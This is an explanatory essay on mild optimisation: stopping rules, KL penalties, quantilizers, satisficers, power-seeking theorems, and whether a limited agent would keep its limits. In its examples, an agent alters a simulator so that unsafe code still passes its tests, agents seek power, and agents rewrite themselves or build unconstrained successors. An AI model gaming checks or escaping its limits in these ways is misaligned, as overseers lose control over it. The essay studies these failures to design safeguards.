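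The rule is pessimistic, because north is also 45° from north-east. A walker who really wanted to go north-east would gain 97 metres for every 100 walked along the second fence. Knowing only the angle, we cannot tell this walker from the other one, so the rule stops both.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in simulated worlds, including grids, random networks of states and branching trees. They generated pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two to make proxies at various distances from the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder, and the stopping rule prevented the fall in every case.

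However, the rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. In the random networks, where the average loss was about 10%, half the runs lost almost nothing and a few lost nearly everything. The average loss was positive in every type of world, so an agent that ignored the rule and optimised the proxy fully would usually have done better on average. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential. The random rewards in their experiments included no disasters large enough to make the rule clearly worth the average loss.

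The guarantee also depends on a correct bound on the angle. If the bound θ is too large, the agent stops sooner than it needs to, and if it is too small, the agent may, in the worst case, do as badly as one that never stops. Karwowski and colleagues generated both rewards themselves, so they could calculate the angle. Designers would have to estimate it, perhaps from the amount of data behind the proxy or from expert judgements of the true reward. Those judgements may be a poor guide to situations the experts have never seen.

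These simulations limit how strongly an algorithm optimises a policy, not how long a finished agent thinks. The theorem compares any two policies, so designers could in principle treat an agent's behaviour under each thinking budget as a separate policy and test whether the next increase is safe. They would need to estimate how often the agent takes each action in each state under both budgets, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that such estimates can take a lot of resources and be noisy in large environments.

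### When rare errors are very large

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually restrain optimisation in another way, by penalising the model for moving away from the base model they started with. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give every response the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward model depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

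An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, suppose the reward model overrates a response from the base model by more than t with probability 1/t². An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million responses. A new model that copies the base model 99% of the time and gives one of these responses the other 1% raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.08.

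The new model can get the same gain while departing even less from the base model. One in a trillion of the base model's responses has an error above a million. If the new model raises that to one in 100,000, the average proxy reward again rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is about 0.00015. In this case, no limit on KL divergence, however strict, caps the proxy reward. If the error were light-tailed, for example exceeding t with probability e^(−t), both changes would need a KL divergence of about 10.

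These huge proxy gains need not bring any true gain. The new model is almost identical to the base model, and its few unusual responses score well because of errors, not quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that when true value is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true value is no higher than the base model's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although they proved only that the optimisation can achieve nothing, not that it makes the model worse.

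The result reverses if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value is unbounded. True value then grows without limit as the designers relax the penalty, so a stricter penalty only makes the model less useful. Kwa and colleagues found a similar split for an agent that picks at random among the options above a threshold, as some satisficers do. As the threshold rises, true value keeps rising if the error is light-tailed enough, but the gain in true value eventually disappears if the error is heavy-tailed enough.

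Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of responses, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model, and found rewards broadly consistent with light tails. They then searched for text that would get an extreme reward. Giving the best text they found in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These models therefore seem safe from this failure. But Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality, so the reassuring theorem may not apply either, and they warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

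A cap on search limits rare errors in a way that a cap on KL divergence does not. Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as it was in a single draw. If an error above 1,000 occurs once in a million draws, the best of 10 contains such an error at most once in 100,000 cases, however wrong the reward model is. This holds even though the best of 10 has a KL divergence of about 1.4 from the base model, much more than the 0.08 in the example above. By the same reasoning, the expected harm is at most n times the average harm of one draw. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, rely on a similar bound. Using the bound doesn't require knowing the proxy's errors, but it does require a base model that rarely does serious harm. The bound gives little protection once n is large enough to offset that rarity.

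### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy can fail badly because it omits some of the features that matter, as well as because of heavy tails. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, studies such incomplete proxies. Karwowski and colleagues summarise the result as showing that optimising one can be arbitrarily bad under certain assumptions.

When resources are scarce, pursuing a flawed proxy can improve the true value up to a point. Suppose a hospital has ten nurses, who can divide their time between the emergency department and the wards. With *a* nurses in the emergency department and *b* on the wards, the true value is ln(*a*) + ln(*b*), but the hospital's proxy counts only the emergency department, so it is ln(*a*). The hospital starts with two nurses in the emergency department and eight on the wards, for a true value of 2.77. Moving three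 nurses from the wards to the emergency department improves the proxy and also raises the true value to its maximum of 3.22.

Further moves still improve the proxy but reduce the true value. With nine nurses in the emergency department, the true value is 2.20. Moving nine-tenths of the last nurse's time there adds only 0.1 to the proxy but reduces the true value to about −0.01, and the true value falls without limit as the time left for the wards approaches zero. Because the most harmful moves come last and improve the proxy least, a penalty on computation could stop an agent before it reaches them, unless the stakes were high enough for such small gains to outweigh the penalty.

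### Planning ahead with an inaccurate model

A short planning horizon can help even if the objective is correct. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that have the right reward but learn how the world works from limited data. Planning over a shorter horizon ignores some later rewards, which makes the plan worse. But a longer horizon lets more policies appear optimal, so the agent has more chances to choose one that looks good only because of errors in its model. With little data, an agent can therefore do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate it.

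The best planning horizon depends on the accuracy of the agent's model, as a simplified calculation shows. If the model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, a forecast of 14 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake. With probability 0.99, the forecast can run to 69 steps before that happens. An agent that shortens its horizon because its model is poor therefore has good reason to lengthen it as the model improves, so this kind of restraint fades as the agent becomes more capable, whether or not its objective has improved.

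For flawed objectives, the evidence that short horizons help is weaker. In further simulations, Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward fell less in agents that gave less weight to later rewards, but this weight explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of the fall.

### Danger from competence

The proofs so far concern agents that do worse than they could have. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a flawed objective leads to disaster. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. One is the best policy that uses no information about the world or about what the designers want. The other is a very capable agent that optimises an objective unrelated to the true one.

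The first baseline can be far safer than the second. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random score would rearrange the world to increase that score. In a more practical example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A random program would be unlikely to do as much damage, because it would rarely get a change accepted.

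Marklund and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much information about the true objective the proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold. The bound is the product of two quantities. One grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The other is 1 divided by the highest probability, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. If any given outcome will probably be unattainable, the designers must specify many safe alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest this could mean millions or billions of outcomes, each requiring terabytes to describe.

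The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the figure for optimising an unrelated objective is 0.001 (including an allowance for variation), and no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a million. The first quantity is then about 4 bits, and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Designers could easily supply that much, although meeting a lower bound does not guarantee safety. If safe outcomes are far rarer than in this example, the bound becomes impractically large. The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, though people's preferences probably have more structure than that.

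Marklund and colleagues also have a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It uses a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. However little information the designers provide, there is some proxy and some strength of optimisation for which the agent does better than those policies, provided that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The law shows that a useful middle setting exists, but it gives no method for finding it and doesn't apply to every proxy designers might already have. The improvement could also be very small.

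### A cap without a known breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the most general argument for a limit. It gives two reasons why a trained model will not do exactly what its developers want. The training objective leaves out part of what they want, and training on limited data with limited computation never satisfies even that objective perfectly. The paper then draws on results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the effect of strong optimisation when such error remains. If the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier by comparison, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

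Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't tell in advance which case applies, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal, and developers rely on a flawed proxy because they don't have one. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, whose errors can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves out. Since the breaking point is unknown and a loss of control could be irreversible, they call for a "principled limit" on optimisation. Developers could apply it by ending training early, with a safety margin, or by restricting what the model can represent.

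The argument is stronger as a reason for caution than as a guide to setting a cap. The proofs about tails cover particular families of distributions, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not show clearly heavy tails, so it is a conjecture that the default is harmful. Setting a safety margin also requires knowing where the breaking point is. If nobody can locate it, a cap could lie beyond it and give false assurance, or lie so far below it that developers lose most of the benefit and have a strong incentive to raise the cap. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues determines where to stop, but it requires a bound on the proxy's error, which is the kind of knowledge that Maier and colleagues believe developers lack.

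Developers can still reasonably set a cap without knowing exactly where further optimisation becomes harmful. Suppose the next increase in optimisation would bring a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't. The increase is worth making only if the chance of harm is below about one in a thousand. Developers must then show that the chance is that low, and can stop if they lack the evidence. The cap therefore depends on a judgement about the size of the possible loss, which the theorems do not supply.

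Karwowski and colleagues also describe a way to use the stopping point to gather information. The agent optimises the proxy until, under the rule, a further step might reduce true reward. The designers then use a more resource-intensive evaluation to improve the proxy and tighten the bound on its error, and the agent continues to the next doubtful step. Karwowski and colleagues proved that this process reaches the best policy for the true reward after a finite number of evaluations, and that true reward never falls on the way. The proof assumes that the evaluations become as accurate as necessary and that every bound they provide is correct.

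## Agents designed not to maximise

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule halts a maximiser partway, but designers can apply it only if they can bound the proxy's error. Designers can instead build an agent that never looks for the best option. The guarantees for such an agent depend on where its options come from, not on the size of the proxy's error.

### What a satisficer picks

A satisficer's threshold settles when its search ends but not which action it ends on.

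Suppose an agent carries out the first plan it considers that has at least a 95% chance of getting a car painted. Painting it by hand has a 96% chance, and seizing a paint factory and posting guards around the car has a 99.99% chance. The agent will paint the car by hand if it considers everyday plans first, but it will seize the factory if it considers the plans in the opposite order. Any safety here therefore comes from the process that generates the plans, because that process determines their order.

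Satisficers can also differ in how they choose among actions they have already tried. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) studies a satisficer that scores each action by multiplying the number of times it has tried the action by the amount the action's average reward exceeds the threshold, called the aspiration level. If the aspiration level is 0.3, an action tried seven times with an average reward of 0.4 scores 0.7, and an action tried twice with an average of 0.6 scores 0.6. This agent therefore chooses the more familiar action, although the standard satisficer would choose the other for its higher average reward.

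If a satisficer's aspiration level lies between the values of the best and second-best actions, only the best action meets it, and satisficing becomes the same as optimising. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call this the optimal level because their aim is efficiency. It is a risk for a designer who wants mild behaviour, since raising the level to get better results can turn the agent into a maximiser without any change to the rule.

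### Choosing at random from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed replacing the accidental order with an explicit probability distribution. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. With q = 1 the agent imitates the distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes more likely to choose the highest-scoring action that the distribution can produce.

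The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the top fraction have Q(a) = 0. Actions inside it had a total probability of q and must now add up to 1, so the quantilizer multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/q (or by less, for an action on the boundary). Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls the quantilizer property. Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative and which nobody needs to know. Summing over all actions,

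expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (expected cost of the trusted distribution)/q

If an action drawn from the trusted distribution has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds however the harm is distributed, even in the worst case, where the proxy ranks all the harmful actions at the top. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even though nobody can vouch for any particular apple. The bound also limits the chance that the quantilizer builds an unrestrained maximiser, provided that such actions are rare in the trusted distribution.

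Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, a rule gets the highest expected score by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to that limit and dropping the rest.

Some rules that look similar have no such guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an agent that maximises its proxy score plus a bonus for behaving like a human. This agent still tends to settle on a single action. If a person would take that action once in a billion times, the agent's expected harm could be a billion times the human average, despite the bonus.

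### The same bound for a capped search

Capping the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling gives a similar guarantee. If each of n candidate plans is catastrophic with probability p, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is at most the sum of these probabilities, np. If p is one in a million and n is 100, the bound is one in ten thousand, the same as for the quantilizer.

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion of the idea, calls taking the best of N samples a simpler method that is almost as good as a quantilizer. If we rank actions by their percentile in the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks an action at the 99.5th percentile on average. The best of 100 samples averages the 99th, because about 37% of the time none of the 100 falls in the top 1%.

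The budget controls n, the number of candidate plans, and the generator that produces them controls p, the chance that a given plan is catastrophic. A smaller cap can therefore allow more risk than a larger one. With a cap of 100 and a generator that produces a catastrophic plan once in a thousand tries, the bound on the risk is 10%. With a cap of 10,000 and a generator that does so once in a billion tries, the bound is one in 100,000. If further training changes the generator, the risk can change even when developers keep the cap fixed.

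The actual risk may be well below np. If the score is unrelated to harm, the agent chooses a catastrophic plan with probability p regardless of n. If the score always ranks catastrophic plans last, a longer search makes the agent safer, because it would choose one only if every candidate were catastrophic. A longer search increases the risk only to the extent that catastrophic plans tend to score higher than others.

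Many agents revise the best plan so far instead of drawing each candidate afresh, so later candidates are variations on plans that already scored well. If dangerous plans tend to score higher, p rises as the search goes on, and the bound becomes the sum of each candidate's p. Multiplying n by the p of the first draft would then underestimate the risk.

### When nobody knows p

Both bounds multiply a number that designers must estimate, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. Testing gives only weak assurance about rare events. If a generator produces N plans and none is catastrophic, we can be 95% confident only that p, the chance that a plan is catastrophic, is below about 3/N. After 10,000 clean plans, p could still be three in 10,000, and a search over 100 candidates could include a catastrophic plan 3% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that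 p is below one in a million would take about three million clean plans. Someone able to recognise a catastrophe in advance would have to check each one, and the test situations would have to resemble those the agent will meet.

Demski and Garrabrant also warn that it is tempting to tighten the selection by lowering q. Performance seems to improve as the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. If the base rate of catastrophe is one in a million, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the upper bound on its probability from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A hundred trial runs at the riskier setting would probably show better scores and no catastrophe.

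### Harm that builds up over many choices

The guarantee covers a single choice. If each choice carries a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, an agent that makes 10,000 independent choices has about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. A company that runs many copies of the agent reaches 10,000 choices sooner.

A quantilizer's guarantee protects less against harm that arises only from a combination of choices. Suppose a bank's loan officer decides each loan independently and gives one in ten to property developers, and the bank fails only if ten loans in a row go to them. The chance of this is one in ten billion. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 replaces the officer, using the officer's habits as its trusted distribution and a proxy that ranks property developers first, it gives them every loan. Each of these decisions is ten times as likely as it was under the officer, which the guarantee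 allows, but together they make the bank certain to fail. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games of this sort.

The designers could apply the rule to the whole sequence of loans instead, so that the agent picks from the top tenth of all ten-loan sequences. The chance of failure is then at most one in a billion, but the agent has very little room to improve on the officer. If scores are normally distributed and the agent makes 100 independent choices, quantilizing the whole sequence improves the average score by only a tenth as much as quantilizing each choice separately. This fraction shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

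### Hidden losses and hidden benefits

Carey worked out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. The analysis splits the true objective into an explicit reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden loss. People may forget to mention things they care about, but their own demonstrations should mostly respect those things, so Carey assumes that the average hidden loss in the demonstrations is at most k.

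If the hidden part of the reward can be very bad but never good, a quantilizer guarantees at least the average explicit reward of the top fraction q minus k/q, where k is the most hidden harm expected from plain imitation. Suppose explicit rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and k is 0.01. Plain imitation guarantees 0.49, while a quantilizer with q = 0.14 guarantees about 0.86. With q = 0.01 the guarantee falls to about zero, because the possible hidden harm is a hundred times larger than under imitation and cancels the explicit reward. If k were 0.5 or more, imitation would give the best guarantee.

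The result changes if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Suppose 1% of a person's actions do hidden harm of 1,000 and another 1% do hidden good of 1,000. These effects cancel on average, so imitating the person does no net harm in expectation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might select exactly the harmful 1%. The original bound on expected harm still holds, but the trusted distribution's expected harm was already high because it leaves out the good. Carey proved that only pure imitation keeps a guarantee in such cases. *When to use quantilization* treats these cases as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, where ordinary actions may have large effects far in the future, and leaves open whether narrower tasks avoid the problem.

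Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. In another, the reward rose the further right a car was, and the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In the third, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers, which learned by copying the highest-scoring human attempts, did better than the maximisers on the true objective in all three tasks.

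Compared with simple imitation of all the human attempts, the strictest quantilizer did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. These results don't contradict the theory, because the trained agents only approximated true quantilizers. But the experiments are better evidence against maximising a flawed reward than for quantilizing instead of copying people.

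### When the reward signal is wrong

Random choice can also protect an agent whose reward signal is faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that receive a wrong reward in a few states, such as a household robot that gets an inflated reading in the shower. A maximiser seeks out the faulty reading. Even an agent that uses the reading only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it also settles on one reading and can't find out whether the state that produces it is faulty.

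Everitt and colleagues' quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. Suppose there are 1,000 states with rewards between 0 and 1, and one state is corrupt. The best threshold is 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common enough for at least 3.2% of states, about 32, to exceed this. The agent then has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt state, and any other state it picks gives at least 0.968. Its average true reward is therefore at least about 0.94, which is at most about 0.06 below the best possible. A maximiser's shortfall under similar conditions can be close to 1.

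The proof requires that the agent can reach every state and stay there, which few real environments allow. Visiting every state once is also a bad idea if a single visit could be catastrophic.

The result also depends on what the agent randomises over. In another example, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher reading. An agent that picks among actions with some randomness almost always ends up in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. An agent that picks at random between the two states avoids it half the time. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies fails for the same reason, since many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that spreads its choice across policies rewarded in different states, but it must estimate the value of every policy,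 and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

### Why weaker optimisation can still favour power

Researchers worry that capable agents will seek power because power helps with almost any objective. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that agents following many non-maximising decision rules also tend to seek power. By their definition, an agent seeks power when it moves to positions from which it could do well at a wide range of objectives. Staying alive and keeping options open usually count as seeking power.

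They illustrate the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has three outcomes, in which the character dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose these are worth 10, 5 and 0 in one of the six possible orders. A maximiser survives in four of the orders and dies in the two where death is worth 10. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0, and survives half the time in the other four. Averaged over all six orders, both agents survive two-thirds of the time, as does an agent that ignores the values and picks an outcome at random. Optimising less hard doesn't change this average, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

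The theorem generalises this count. A decision rule takes some parameter, such as a utility function. The rule is retargetable from a smaller set of outcomes A to a larger set B if, whenever a parameter makes the agent favour A, swapping the values of some outcomes makes it favour B. If every parameter favouring A has n such swapped versions, and no two parameters share a version, then at least n times as many of the permuted parameters favour B as favour A. If one direction leads to 500 times as many options as another, it is the better choice for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

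Turner and Tadepalli showed that the result applies to best-of-k sampling, satisficing and quantilizing, as well as to maximising and minimising utility. It extends to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

However, the theorem has several conditions:

- The larger set must contain n copies of the smaller one, so that the outcomes can trade places.
- The count treats every permuted utility function as equal, but developers don't choose objectives by shuffling values at random.
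- The agent must choose among final outcomes, which is different from acting at random. In Turner and Tadepalli's comparison, turning a steering wheel at random differs from driving to a randomly chosen destination.

The proofs for best-of-k and quantilizing also assume that the agent draws its options uniformly from everything it could bring about, which a quantilizer based on human behaviour doesn't do. If people seize power in one plan out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten thousand choices, whatever its utility function. This protection comes from the trusted distribution, so a quantilizer without one, or a satisficer that picks evenly among all acceptable outcomes, has the same tendency as a maximiser.

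An agent can also lack the tendency because it isn't competent enough. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could retarget it to later rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, since much of their usefulness comes from being able to pursue many different goals. A very tight cap on search might keep an agent as harmless as DQN, but it would also severely limit what the agent could be used for.

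### Is the lost performance worth it?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argued that satisficers and quantilizers were unlikely to be worthwhile, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, which would greatly reduce performance. The paper did not test this prediction, but the mathematics of quantilizing partly supports it. A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was among the human attempts it draws on, and this limit applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If people solve a certain problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in ten thousand.

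The loss in performance can be small on easier tasks. If people do a job well 20% of the time, and the proxy ranks those attempts highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 does it well every time, with at most five times the human level of risk. The objection is therefore strongest for the tasks people most want help with, whose solutions they would almost never think of themselves.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues for building systems that are very capable within one domain but lack the abilities outside it that could make them uncontrollable. Mateusz calls the range between too weak to be useful and too strong to be safe the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities", and offers AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, as an existing example. A more ambitious example would be a laboratory assistant that searches for new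 drugs and tests them. It would understand chemistry but not how to persuade people or copy itself to other computers, and an outside party would check each experiment before it ran. The assistant would also favour drugs similar to those already tested, which, like using a trusted distribution, lowers p without changing n.

Mateusz acknowledges that nobody has shown that the zone exists, or that a system inside it would stay there as it learned. In areas such as medical research and self-driving cars, the abilities that bring large benefits are hard to separate from those that could do serious damage. Some of the evidence that abilities can be separated comes from the uneven skills of language models in early 2025. One model, for example, answered PhD-level questions but couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe. Nobody designed those gaps, and later models may not have them.

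The two positions conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind's document also favours agents that carry out well-scoped tasks with clearly limited resources, arguing that curing diseases or addressing climate change takes deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. It objects to making an agent worse at everything. Tasks such as automating AI safety research are difficult for both positions, because the useful ideas may be ones that no trusted person would have produced. Mateusz would use bounded systems only for parts of that research that people can reliably check, and rules them out for the field as a whole because people don't yet understand it well enough to know what the bounds should be.

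## Whether a limited agent would keep its limit

The bound on a quantilizer's risk holds only while the agent keeps quantilizing. An agent that can rewrite its own program, or write a new one, can choose whether to keep its limit, and it makes that choice by the same rule it uses for everything else. The limit lasts only if that rule neither favours nor allows a version of the agent without it.

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it would approve of a successor that thinks the same way in that respect. It is reflectively stable if it would build only such successors. An agent that values only paperclips is stable in its goal, because a successor with another goal would make fewer paperclips. A satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it would accept another satisficer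 but may also accept a maximiser.

### The satisficer's easy way out

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9, a 90% chance of making 10 is enough. A satisficer with such a plan could instead turn itself into a maximiser. The maximiser could follow the same plan, and would abandon it only for one with higher expected utility, so converting also reaches the target. If the plan is complicated and the conversion is simple, converting is the easier option. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed rules against such conversions, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

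This shows that a satisficer may convert, which is weaker than the title's claim that it wants to. A commenter on the post gave an example in which it does want to. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she can turn them down to get 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target, so her expected winnings are 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9, so its expected winnings would be 9. Before the toss, becoming a maximiser is therefore the only option that meets Sally's target, which means that a satisficer in this situation is not reflectively consistent.

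Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, but she would choose the same strategy as a maximiser. Another commenter noted that a satisficer that commits in advance still differs from a maximiser when several strategies meet the target, because it can choose among them in its usual way.

Other replies tried to repair the satisficer. An agent that already meets its target as a satisficer has no need to become a maximizer, but its rule gives it no reason not to. Requiring the agent to stay above the target after reaching it makes the problem worse. Armstrong points out that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

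Preventing a satisficer from editing its own code doesn't solve the problem, because it could still build a separate maximiser to gather resources. One commenter considered this the more realistic danger, since the maximiser might carry on unsupervised after the satisficer was satisfied. GreaterWrong's entry on mild optimization adds that a shift to maximising need not involve a whole new agent. At many points in an agent's reasoning, a step that takes the highest-ranked option is as easy to add as one that picks at random among the good ones.

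### Agents that would not convert

A satisficer can become a maximiser because extra expected utility never counts against it. One commenter suggested an agent that scores 1 if it expects between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 otherwise. This agent would refuse to become a paperclip maximiser because it would then expect more than 11. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) develops a similar design, in which too much expected utility is as bad as too little.

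In Armstrong's example, the agent wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. One of them, picked at random, will be unavailable, and the agent must choose between the other two. Always taking the better action, as a maximiser would, averages 8.3, which is too high, and always taking the worse one averages 1.7, which is too low. The only fixed policies that average 5 are circular, for example choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. No maximiser of any utility function has such preferences, so this agent can't reach its range by becoming a maximiser.

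The design avoids conversion but is not much safer. The agent can also reach an expected utility of 5 by tossing a coin to choose between an extreme plan worth 10 and a useless one worth 0, so it might still carry out the extreme plan half the time. Armstrong conceded in the comments that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer in this respect. The agent is also highly unstable and would usually rewrite itself very quickly, though not necessarily into a maximiser.

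### Why a quantilizer might stop picking at random

A random choice can't have a higher expected score than the best option it might select. A quantilizer that picks evenly among ten plans scoring 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 0.99 averages 0.945, while a version that always took the top plan would get 0.99. A quantilizer that uses its proxy score to judge changes to its own program will therefore rank "always take the top plan" above its current rule. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* gives the general result that an agent with an ordinary utility function has an incentive to stop randomising among options that are not equally good.

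GreaterWrong's entry nevertheless says a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer". The two claims are compatible, because a quantilizer doesn't always do what it ranks highest, and it will rarely rewrite itself as a maximizer if such rewrites are rare in its trusted distribution. But writing optimisers is a normal part of some jobs. Suppose one in 500 of the solutions people write for a scheduling problem contains an unrestricted optimiser, and these solutions score best. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then choose such a solution 20% of the time.

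*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* also describes an agent with its own reason to keep randomising. Suppose ten plans have equal scores, but the agent believes that one of them is worthless and can't tell which. If it commits to one plan, in the worst case it gets nothing. If it picks at random, it succeeds nine times in ten whichever plan is bad. The essay's agent assumes that its proxy may be wrong anywhere, but that the average error over the trusted distribution is below some limit. Quantilizing gives the best worst-case result under that assumption, so the agent quantilizes. A theorem shows that if the agent revises its view of the possible objectives in a certain way as it learns, it never expects to gain by rewriting itself to pursue something else.

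This result requires a lot from the agent and its designers. The revision depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, which may be hard to calculate. The agent keeps randomising because it assumes a limit on the proxy's error, but it is safe only if that assumption is true.

Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, lists finding a reflectively stable decision rule suited to agents with limited computing power as an open problem.

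### Making thought costly to the agent

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers an agent that is still a maximiser but has a penalty for thinking in its utility function. Kinniment suggests that the resulting restraint might be reflectively stable by default, because the penalty is part of what the agent values. A satisficer, by contrast, loses nothing by dropping its threshold, which is separate from what it values.

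In the ticket machine example, with a fee of 0.02 per plan, the agent stops at the first plan worth more than 0.8 and makes 0.8 on average after fees. Suppose it considers building a successor that ignores the fee and searches until it finds a plan worth more than 0.99, which would take 100 plans on average. If the agent counts the fee for all of those plans, it values the successor at about −1.0 and has good reason not to build it.

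The penalty on computation could also help by giving the agent a reason to turn itself off once a task is nearly complete, because further computation may add less value than the penalty takes away. However, designers would struggle to penalise deciding on a plan without also penalising carrying it out, so the penalty would also favour plans that are simple to execute, whether or not they are the ones the designers want.

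### Handing the thinking to a successor

The main objection is that the agent may count only its own thinking. A commenter on Kinniment's post asked why it wouldn't build a copy of itself without the constraint, since it wants to think efficiently but doesn't care whether its "children" do. In the ticket example, the agent would then lose nothing when the successor examined 100 plans. It would value the successor at 0.995 minus whatever it lost by building it, and would build it if that loss was below about 0.195, the amount it loses by examining ten plans itself.

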